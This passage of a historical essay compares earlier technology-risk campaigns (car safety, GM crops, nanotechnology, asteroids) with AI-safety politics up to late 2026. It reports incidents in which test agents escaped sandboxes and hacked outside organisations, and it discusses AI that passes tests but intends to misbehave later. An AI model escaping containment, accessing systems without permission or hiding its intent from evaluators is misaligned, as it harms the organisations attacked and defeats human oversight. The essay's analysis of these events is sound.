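The campaign for car safety, which Hibbard took as his model, was slower to produce a law. American doctors had complained since the 1930s about injuries from hard dashboards, and by the 1950s engineers were crashing cars in tests and recommending seat belts. Congress held hearings but had still not set general safety standards for new cars by 1965, when roughly 47,000 Americans died on the roads.

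That November Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look for discreditable information about him. When this came out, the company's president had to apologise to Nader at a Senate hearing in March 1966. No member of either house of Congress voted against the safety bill that summer, and President Johnson signed it in September, ten months after the book appeared.

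Nader's campaign doesn't fit Hibbard's expectation that a movement would come first and force a law through. Nader had no mass organisation when the car safety law passed in 1966. He sued General Motors for invading his privacy, settled for $425,000 in 1970, and spent the money on the consumer groups that became famous over the following decade. The movement was more useful after the law passed, when somebody had to keep watching the regulators.

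Nader also had advantages that no AI campaigner could have had in 2003. Almost every voter knew somebody who had been in a crash. Remedies such as seat belts already existed, and engineers could show that they worked by testing them with crash dummies. If a rule turned out badly, the government could change it for next year's cars. Hibbard wanted a law against a danger that had not killed anyone, and the remedy he drafted might itself have killed people.

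### From "wow" to "yuck"

Nobody at the 2003 hearing wanted to repeat what had happened with genetically modified food. Colvin, the Rice University chemist, told the House Committee on Science that every new technology begins with a high "wow index" because its promoters talk about the benefits. If they handle the public's concerns badly, she said, "wow" turns into "yuck" and then into "bankrupt". She thought this had happened to modified crops, although nobody had sound evidence that they were harmful. In her view, the companies had no answer when opponents attacked because they had failed to produce and share safety data.

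She contrasted this with the Human Genome Project, whose founders had set money aside from the start to study its ethical and social effects. When she spoke, she gave the share as at least 3%, but her written statement gave it as 5% in one place and "three to five percent" in another. The figures differ because the share varied by agency and over time. James Watson, who led the NIH's part of the project, promised about 3% in 1988. The NIH later raised its share to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which paid for the rest of the federal project, spent about 3%.

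Colvin believed that the debate this money paid for was why so few people opposed the genome project. That is possible, but people also had less reason to object to the project because, unlike modified crops, it did not end up in their food. The history of insulin suggests that having less reason to object mattered more than the ethics fund. American regulators approved insulin from genetically modified bacteria in 1982, years before the fund existed, and diabetics, who could see how it benefited them, accepted it with little fuss. Gil Gutknecht, a Minnesota Republican on the committee, made a similar point when he said that the companies had done a fabulous job of selling modified crops to farmers and a miserable job of selling the benefits to consumers.

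Regulation had not prevented the reaction either. The European Community required official approval for releasing genetically modified organisms from 1990, before any modified food was in the shops. But modified soya arrived from America in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had long called safe. Europeans were now told that the soya was safe, when they had just learned not to trust the same assurance about beef. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops.

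"Bankrupt" was an exaggeration, since about four-fifths of the soya grown in the United States was genetically modified by 2003. The successful campaign also did harm. Kurzweil complained at the hearing that Zambia and Zimbabwe had rejected food aid under pressure from European activists. If the crops were safe, fear of them did more harm to hungry people there than the crops would have.

Colvin drew her lesson for promoters of nanotechnology, who wanted to avoid alarm. Activists who wanted to cause alarm could conclude instead that the public can stop a product without proof of danger if people distrust the seller and gain nothing from buying it. This would be hard to repeat with AI, because many people find it useful. European shoppers could also protect themselves by reading a label, but refusing to use AI doesn't protect anyone from a superhuman machine that a company builds elsewhere.

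The ethics fund is a better precedent. Congress was willing to reserve a share of a research budget for studying the consequences, ten years before the committee refused to do so for nanotechnology. Such money can overcome a problem that Colvin described at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency got more than a hundred proposals for research on environmental uses of nanotechnology, but only a handful when it offered much smaller grants for research on its possible harms. The fund did not produce laws quickly, however. Scholars warned from the beginning that employers and health insurers might misuse genetic tests, and Congress did not forbid this until 2008.

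### Grey goo

Nanotechnology also had early activists, often the same people who campaigned about AI. Eric Drexler warned about runaway self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson that year. The Institute drafted safety guidelines in 1999. At the hearing, Kurzweil described their cornerstone as a rule against releasing self-copying machines into the natural environment. The rule was voluntary, and such machines could not yet be built.

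Peterson told the committee that people in her field had considered a moratorium more than a decade earlier and rejected it as unworkable, because law-abiding countries would only hand the lead to others. She also argued that delay could be more dangerous than speed. A project to build molecular factories would have to be large if it started right away, so everyone would be able to watch it. As the tools improved, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were harder to monitor. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about AI and faster computers.

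Others did want a moratorium. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, asked governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials until somebody had studied their safety. The group also discussed the self-copying machines. That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

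In their report of July 2004, the two academies rejected a general moratorium and found no evidence that anyone could make self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. But they wanted regulators to treat loose nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces, and wanted companies to avoid releasing the particles into the environment until researchers knew more.

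By then Drexler was trying to dispel the image he had made famous, of self-copying machines running wild. Kurzweil had told Congress in 2003 that nanotechnology would need some self-copying to make anything large. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that factories could make large things using machines that never copied themselves, so nobody needed to build anything that could run wild by accident. They still worried that someone might build such a machine on purpose.

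Grey goo had spread the warning faster than a technical paper could, but it then made the warning easy for scientists to dismiss. No government had to decide what to do about runaway replicators, and the rules that followed concerned particles. In 2006 Berkeley made companies disclose what they knew about the safety of the nanoparticles they handled, and in 2009 the European Union wrote special rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* counts $20.9 billion in federal spending on nanotechnology from 2001 to 2015 and lists products such as stain-resistant clothing and clear sunscreen. It also mentions a European Parliament committee that voted in 2014 for a moratorium on nanomaterials in food.

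Engineers could make useful nanotechnology without the feature that frightened people, and had no commercial reason to add it. Superhuman AI differs in an important way, because the ability to outthink people is both what makes it dangerous and the reason to build it. Even so, a sceptic in 2003 could fairly have expected it to go the same way as nanotechnology.

### A comet hits another planet

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and three colleagues published evidence that an impact from space had killed the dinosaurs. A few astronomers were already looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth, but they had little money and were somewhat embarrassed by the subject. Congress asked NASA for a study in 1990. Two years later a team of astronomers proposed a network of six telescopes to find nearly all such asteroids wider than a kilometre, but Congress did not fund it.

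In July 1994 the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter one after another for almost a week. They left dark marks, some wider than the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Before the week was over, the House science committee had voted to tell NASA to find the large asteroids within ten years. NASA adopted that goal in 1998. In 2005 Congress ordered it to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, a deadline it missed. It did find more than 90% of the kilometre-wide ones, spending about $4 million a year on the search during the 2000s.

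This case resembles the AI activists' problem in that the astronomers wanted money to prevent an unlikely disaster that no living person had experienced. But asteroids, unlike AI, are not something people profit from or race to build. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and observing it does not change that path. For $4 million a year, politicians could fund a search and measure its progress by the number of objects found.

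### Insiders, events and movements

Insiders moved fastest in these cases. The biologists went from a private worry to binding rules in four years, and Watson promised money for ethics at the start of his project. Their fame helped, but their control over the work probably mattered more. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter could stop their own experiments immediately. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had no such experiments to stop, and the AAAI panel, whose members did lead AI research, mostly saw no reason to stop theirs. Quartz noted that a later AI conference at Asilomar, in 2017, produced principles but no industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous.

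Grace reported two doubts about repeating the biologists' success. The astronomer Martin Rees thought it had depended on the field being small, with less competition and commercial pressure. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. But the companies behaved better than most observers had feared. They followed the NIH's rules voluntarily, and more carefully than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. This is mildly encouraging for AI, as long as the rules cost little compared with the profits from breaking them.

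A visible disaster was neither necessary nor enough to bring about action. The biologists acted without one, while about a million and a half Americans died on the roads before Congress set standards for cars. The events that changed policy mostly gave politicians a reason to adopt existing proposals. The engineers had their list of safer designs in 1966, and the astronomers had a two-year-old plan for a search in 1994. If the comet had hit Jupiter in 1974 instead, the House committee might have been just as impressed, but it would have had no plan to adopt. Hibbard's draft law was at least an attempt to have a proposal ready.

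Mass movements have been most useful against organised opposition. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and over the next nine years protesters in many countries demanded an end to such tests. They could object to fallout in their children's milk without understanding how a bomb was designed. The American and Soviet governments had failed to agree on international control of the bomb, but in 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The near-war over Cuba the year before had also frightened these governments, so the protesters cannot take all the credit.

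But the size of a movement is a poor guide to the size of the danger. Europeans organised far more effectively against genetically modified soya than anyone did against asteroids, though the soya has not been shown to have hurt them. A movement for safe AI could likewise win its largest victories against the AI products people found most distasteful rather than the most dangerous ones.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

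These inferences come from seven cases that are not a random sample. People cite the Einstein letter and Asilomar because they make good stories. Wellerstein told Grace that historians are easily drawn to the drama of lone scientists, but that institutions and administrators like Bush made most of the difference. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about famous movements also applies to famous scientists.

Studying only successful campaigns can mislead. Suppose historians remember ten successful campaigns, eight of them led by respected insiders. A campaigner might conclude that she should recruit insiders. But suppose a hundred other campaigns failed, and insiders led eighty of those. Insiders then led 80% of both the successes and the failures, so the campaigns they led succeeded no more often than the rest. To find this out, she would have to study the failures too.

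Colvin mentioned asbestos at the hearing as a material whose makers had suffered badly for ignoring its effects on health. The campaign against it is much less famous than Asilomar. A British factory inspector reported the harm in 1898. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, even though the inspector was an official, the damage was visible under a microscope, and workers died of it in large numbers. If her case replaced Asilomar in the table, the median wait for a first measure would rise from 12 years to 20.

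The table also leaves out false alarms, except for grey goo, which is included only because the early AI activists talked about it so much. An official in 2003 did not know whether superhuman AI would turn out like fission or like grey goo, and she could not tell from the confidence of the people who warned her or the quality of their science fiction. Even an accurate prediction may lead to the wrong response. Wellerstein recalled that many people at the end of the Second World War foresaw "push-button" wars with nuclear rockets, and that governments did little in response except invest in the rockets.

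Grace's own studies deserve some trust because their findings disappointed MIRI, which published them. MIRI wanted to know whether people had ever averted a danger like the one it worried about. Grace found that Szilard's most famous act had hardly mattered and that the immediate danger Asilomar dealt with had barely existed. However, MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked the Szilard report's conclusions.

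### When the warning is the disaster

All these campaigns could draw on disasters that the world survived. Road deaths came one crash at a time, so engineers could study thousands of wrecks. The bombing of Hiroshima killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945 and showed governments what a larger war would do. Astronomers who warned about impacts had an example that harmed nobody, because they watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

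People may not get such a demonstration of the danger of superhuman AI. In a soft takeoff, weaker machines would probably cause smaller accidents first. In a hard takeoff, the first machine able to show the danger convincingly might also be able to kill everyone. There is no historical example of a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

Grace illustrated how this changes the value of precautions. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes from some laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Similarly, a rule that catches half of all dangerous AI projects would be a great success against fraud or bad medical advice, but it would mainly delay the disaster if a machine needed to escape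 only once.

Kurzweil and Winner disagreed about a version of this problem at the 2003 hearing. Kurzweil thought people could handle self-copying nanomachines as they handled computer viruses, by answering each new attack with a better defence and trying to stay ahead. Winner replied that a computer virus stays inside computers, whereas the new materials would get into people's bodies and the living world. He preferred technologies with reversible effects and wanted researchers to test the others on a small scale before releasing them.

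Winner's advice is sensible, but a small test of AI reveals a problem only if the machine misbehaves during the test. The machine in Yudkowsky's mannequin example would have passed. By contrast, the danger from Berg's bacteria did not depend on whether anyone was watching them. Still, a weaker machine that intends to wait before misbehaving may act too early and do limited damage, as some did in 2026, and give governments the kind of event they had in 1994.

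## What finally moved the public and governments?

Public opinion and law started to change when people began using AI themselves. Years later, in the summer of 2026, AI systems being tested got onto the internet and hacked real organisations, which alarmed politicians in both American parties.

### From a book to a summit

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the word, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. In the book's most famous example, an AI told to make paperclips wipes out humanity and turns the cosmos into a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument to Hibbard, using mannequins instead of paperclips, but Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, could reach people who had never heard of SL4. By the end of 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both publicly warned about AI.

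Officials had also heard the warning by October 2016, when a White House report on the future of AI discussed superintelligent machines. The report did not call the risk impossible, but it advised that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could ask it to explain a tax form or write a sonnet, and usually get a sensible answer. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the timing, though the question was about everyday AI and didn't measure fear of extinction.

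Leading experts spoke up in the same months. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but none did. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public in 2009, but an official who consulted prominent AI researchers in 2023 would have found some of them badly worried.

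That November, the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm, but did not commit to any particular rules. A few days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

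### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Human carelessness contributed. Meta's model, for example, could reach the internet only because someone had set up the test incorrectly.

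In 2003 the activists could not point to any machine that showed the danger, but now there were several, from three of the richest laboratories. These machines were nowhere near taking control of the world. But nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders, and a politician could understand that without having an opinion about hard takeoffs.

People inside the AI companies also warned of the danger. Employees wrote a letter of warning in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that he had said the year before that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". When two lawmakers proposed a ban on superintelligence, also in September, some AI employees supported it publicly.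 Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

An executive may have selfish reasons to give such warnings, since they make his product sound powerful and regulation may burden smaller rivals more than his own company. These motives are much less plausible for an engineer like Scholz, who was asking the government to ban what his employer might build next.

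### Concern and priority

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

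This is far more concern than the activists of 2003 could have hoped for, but people can call many goals important at once. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and most also put a high value on the environment and economic growth. To learn how people rank AI, a pollster has to ask about it alongside other issues.

Several did so before the November congressional elections. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers 16 issues. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites polls by Gallup and by the *New York Times* and Siena. Cato opposes heavy regulation, so it has a reason to choose figures that make AI look unimportant, but Pew's result is similar. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* details the Gallup survey. The exit-poll figure in the last row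 comes from a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, registered voters, published 8 October | Whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote | 44% said yes, which put AI 11th. The economy was first with 84%. |
| Gallup, 1,057 registered voters, 1–19 October | How important each of 11 issues was to their vote | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change. |
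| *New York Times* and Siena, October | The single most important issue in their vote for Congress | Less than 1% named AI and data centres. |
| Exit poll, 3 November | How much AI and data centres affected their vote for Congress | 56% called them a crucial or major factor. |

A voter could honestly have given both of the answers in the last two rows, though they look contradictory. Suppose a nurse in Ohio can barely pay her rent and has just learned that a company wants to build a data centre at the end of her road. She might name the cost of living as her most important issue. When a pollster outside the polling station asks about AI and data centres, she can also say that they were a major factor, because she doesn't have to choose between the two.

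Her answer also doesn't reveal whether she has ever thought about superhuman machines. All four polls asked about AI generally or combined it with data centres. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, with its robots that "came back and killed everybody". In 2003 a reference like that invited a joke at the speaker's expense, but Theusch offered it as something people could relate to.

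By late 2026, most Americans knew that AI might be dangerous. The demand for human control suggests that many also believed it might escape control, though people weren't asked that directly in these polls. Very few ranked AI above the cost of living. Among those who supported Democratic candidates, 54% told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans.

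### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

AI contributed to that result mainly through opposition to data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an analysis by survey researchers. The researchers had surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and found that 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

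A vote against a data centre because it will drain the local reservoir is binding, but it is not a vote against superhuman AI. The company can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute noted that Google had announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Cato also noted that 21 of the 40 successful measures were in Ohio, so the total makes the revolt look more widespread than it was.

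Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the survey researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers argued that the issue probably helped the Democrats. That is plausible, but some voters may have turned against data centres because politicians they already liked did so. Gallup also found that far more voters cared about the weak economy and the war with Iran than about data centres.

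White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the political funds of the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the elections, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. In those races the funds spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners.

AI companies' money went to both sides of the argument about regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival networks. Public First, whose backers include Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter oversight, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is supported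 by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, but many of them had safe seats.

In June, Leading the Future had won its most prominent victory when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that after the November results Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He had an obvious reason to think so, since the network had spent heavily against him. They also found that both networks had mostly stayed out of the general election, so the networks' records are weak evidence of how the wider public votes on AI safety.

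### Binding laws and voluntary promises

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding measures. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them later. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, roughly 500 times the maximum fine under the Illinois audit law.

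American states have passed AI laws, and the federal government has mostly tried to stop them. California passed its law on the largest AI developers in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois in July 2026. These laws are binding, but a developer that publishes the required safety plans and incident reports can still build a superhuman machine.

The industry asked Congress to replace the states' rules with a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces what followed:

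- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
- March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- July 2026: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would regulate the largest developers but stop states from adding certain duties of their own.
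- November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of a new version, which would let stricter state laws survive.

The Senate's vote shows that almost no senator wanted to be seen forbidding states to regulate AI for ten years, though the ninety-nine who voted against doing so did not necessarily all want to regulate it themselves.

Trump's government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he created a process by which developers may share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him at the White House. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and does not rule out later regulation, though Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The American and Chinese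 governments also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks may eventually lead to a treaty, as they did with nuclear tests, but so far neither country has to do anything differently.

Trump does not want to go further than this. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had ordered the government to write "super intelligence" in its documents instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. American officials will therefore use the activists' word, though Trump appears to mean any AI by it. He also worries that China will take the lead if America slows down, which is a serious objection to a halt by one country and the main reason to want an international one.

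In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said the states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objected to a federal proposal to block state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had withdrawn his own bill on AI safety plans and incident reports earlier in the year and intended to reintroduce it.

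More than two dozen members of Congress from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions and to advise Congress what to do. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill would require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement. AI building better AI is the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. Other proposals would make companies keep a "kill switch" or submit to continuous evaluation, but the Associated Press found no consensus on which of them should become law.

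The Democrats will need Republican votes to pass an AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

In early December, the AI restriction closest to passing was a tighter limit on chip sales to China. A spying scandal involving the chip maker Nvidia had led members of both parties to demand it, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding it to the annual defence bill. The limit would slow Chinese laboratories without restricting American ones. Congress may therefore take control of the hardware that advanced AI needs before it agrees that AI itself is the danger.

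### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed going much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence in other countries.

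The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released at the beginning of September, included any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A prosecutor might have argued that this covered products already on sale. Under the 23 September version, described in a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence has to exceed human abilities "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

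Under the new wording, a court would still have to decide whether to compare a system with an average person or the best specialist, and how to count domains. The second test is more relevant to the danger, but an inspector can't safely check directly whether a machine could overthrow the government. She would have to infer that ability from safer tests, which Yudkowsky's mannequin machine would have passed. The temporary pause is easier to enforce, because it applies before anyone has to decide whether a system counts as superintelligent.

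The bill from Sanders and Casar would imprison people for building smarter-than-human AI. It goes much further than the AI clause of 2003, which became law but only directed officials to consider such machines. The bill had not advanced by December 2026, and Gizmodo called it a long shot, "to put it very mildly". It will expire when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new one meets in January 2027. Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, will then be in the majority, though Trump will still be president.

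Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by telling reporters that he would rather people called him an alarmist "than a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". Few politicians would have risked such an answer twenty years earlier.

### What came before what

It would be natural to credit the hacking incidents with all this activity, but the dates don't allow it.

| When | What happened | Binding on AI developers? |
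|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 2023 | Experts' statement on extinction; Bletchley summit | No |
| 2024 | EU passes the AI Act | Yes |
| September 2025 | California passes its law | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York passes its law | Yes |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois passes its audit law | Yes |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | |
| September 2026 | Industry leaders call for a slower pace; Sanders and Casar propose a ban; White House accord; US–China dialogue announced | No |
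| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress; voters limit data centres | Only on where to build |

Legislators in Europe and America passed all the main laws on frontier AI before OpenAI's disclosure, after years in which AI visibly improved and well-known experts warned about it. ChatGPT most likely started this, since so much happened in the twelve months after its release that had not happened in the eight years after Bostrom's book. But it would probably have had much less effect without the experts, because a chatbot that helps with homework doesn't look like a threat to humanity until someone who understands how it works explains why its successors might be.

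Organised campaigners also deserve some credit. The lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement co-sponsored Wiener's first AI safety bill in California. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and Wiener introduced a milder one the next year. Without a persistent legislator and groups willing to support him twice, concern about AI in California might not have led to a law. A newer group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, but it started too late to have caused anything in the table.

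The incidents changed what politicians were willing to propose. Sanders's office gave them as a reason for the ban, and in September ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. Company leaders also gave their warnings after the incidents, though more powerful models and competition between the companies may have influenced them as much. The effect of the hacks on public opinion is less clear. AP-NORC's poll came two months after them, but half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2025.

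Only about four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, and Congress was busy with elections for part of that time. Congress passed its asteroid law eleven years after the comet hit Jupiter. If it passes a strict AI law in 2027, the incidents will look more important than they do in this table.

### Yudkowsky asks for a treaty

Yudkowsky spent the first decade of the debate trying to keep governments away from AI. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop all large training runs worldwide, indefinitely and with no exception for militaries. He wanted them to track every advanced chip sold, and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike if a country refused to cooperate. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now mainly try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt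 and to explain the danger to a wide audience.

MIRI gave two main reasons. The first was that research on making AI safe, including MIRI's own, had gone badly and was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a superhuman machine. By the 2020s, large companies led the field instead of the small team Yudkowsky had hoped for. They trained enormous networks on data and did not fully understand the results, whereas he had expected developers to write a mind line by line. The second reason was that ChatGPT and its successors had made the public and policymakers much more willing to listen.

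The first of these reasons removes his strongest objection to delay. He had argued that waiting helps careless builders, assuming that a careful one could win if everyone hurried. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, the careful team will kill everyone too, and delay is better than any result of the race.

Yudkowsky still thinks, as he told Hibbard, that the winner of the race to build smarter-than-human AI would only be committing suicide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, argues for a treaty on those grounds. A president who believes the title has no reason to build the AI before China does, since Americans would die whichever country succeeded. The treaty would therefore serve each government's own interest, provided its leaders believed the argument. Trump, one of the most important of those leaders, showed in his speech to the United Nations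 that he is far from believing it.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that strategies requiring everyone's cooperation were unworkable. An international halt requires nearly everyone's, and it needs at least as much cooperation now as it did then. He is asking for one because he has given up on the alternatives, which is a reason to try it but not to expect success. A halt is somewhat more practical than it would have been in 2008, because the most advanced AI now depends on huge numbers of specialised chips that governments can count. He and Soares suggested limiting anyone without international supervision to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. Together those chips perform very roughly 10^16 operations a second, about ten times the limit that Hibbard proposed to him in 2003.

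### Frightened voters and excited politicians

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that real machines would begin to surprise people, many would become frightened, and politicians would then get excited. Events followed that order. Machines surprised people first with what they could write and later with the systems they could break into, then voters became worried and politicians noticed. Casar called the 2026 election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans in September, and Senator Ed Markey promised a large number of subpoenas.

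Hibbard also expected jobs to be central to the debate, and Americans in 2026 wanted government protection for workers about as much as they wanted human control of AI. He thought a ban was politically unlikely because AI would keep creating wealth. So far he has been right about that too, since the Sanders–Casar bill had little prospect of passing even after the incidents.

Trump has neither banned nor regulated AI, although 67% of Americans disapprove of how he is handling it. Hibbard was wrong to think that politicians would have to choose one or the other. Such disapproval does a president little political harm when most voters care more about prices. Hibbard compared AI to nuclear power, but unlike the Americans who turned against nuclear power, many of those who distrust AI use the technology directly.

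The order of events also differed from his plan. He wanted public education first, then a broad movement, and then laws. In California and New York, a few legislators, helped by small groups of specialists, got laws passed first, while most voters were paying little attention to the issue. The public became angry later and focused mainly on stopping data centres.

Hibbard also expected the companies that owned the machines to fight regulation, and some did, through Leading the Future. He does not seem to have imagined that the head of one of the richest AI companies would help fund supporters of regulation while continuing to build more powerful models.

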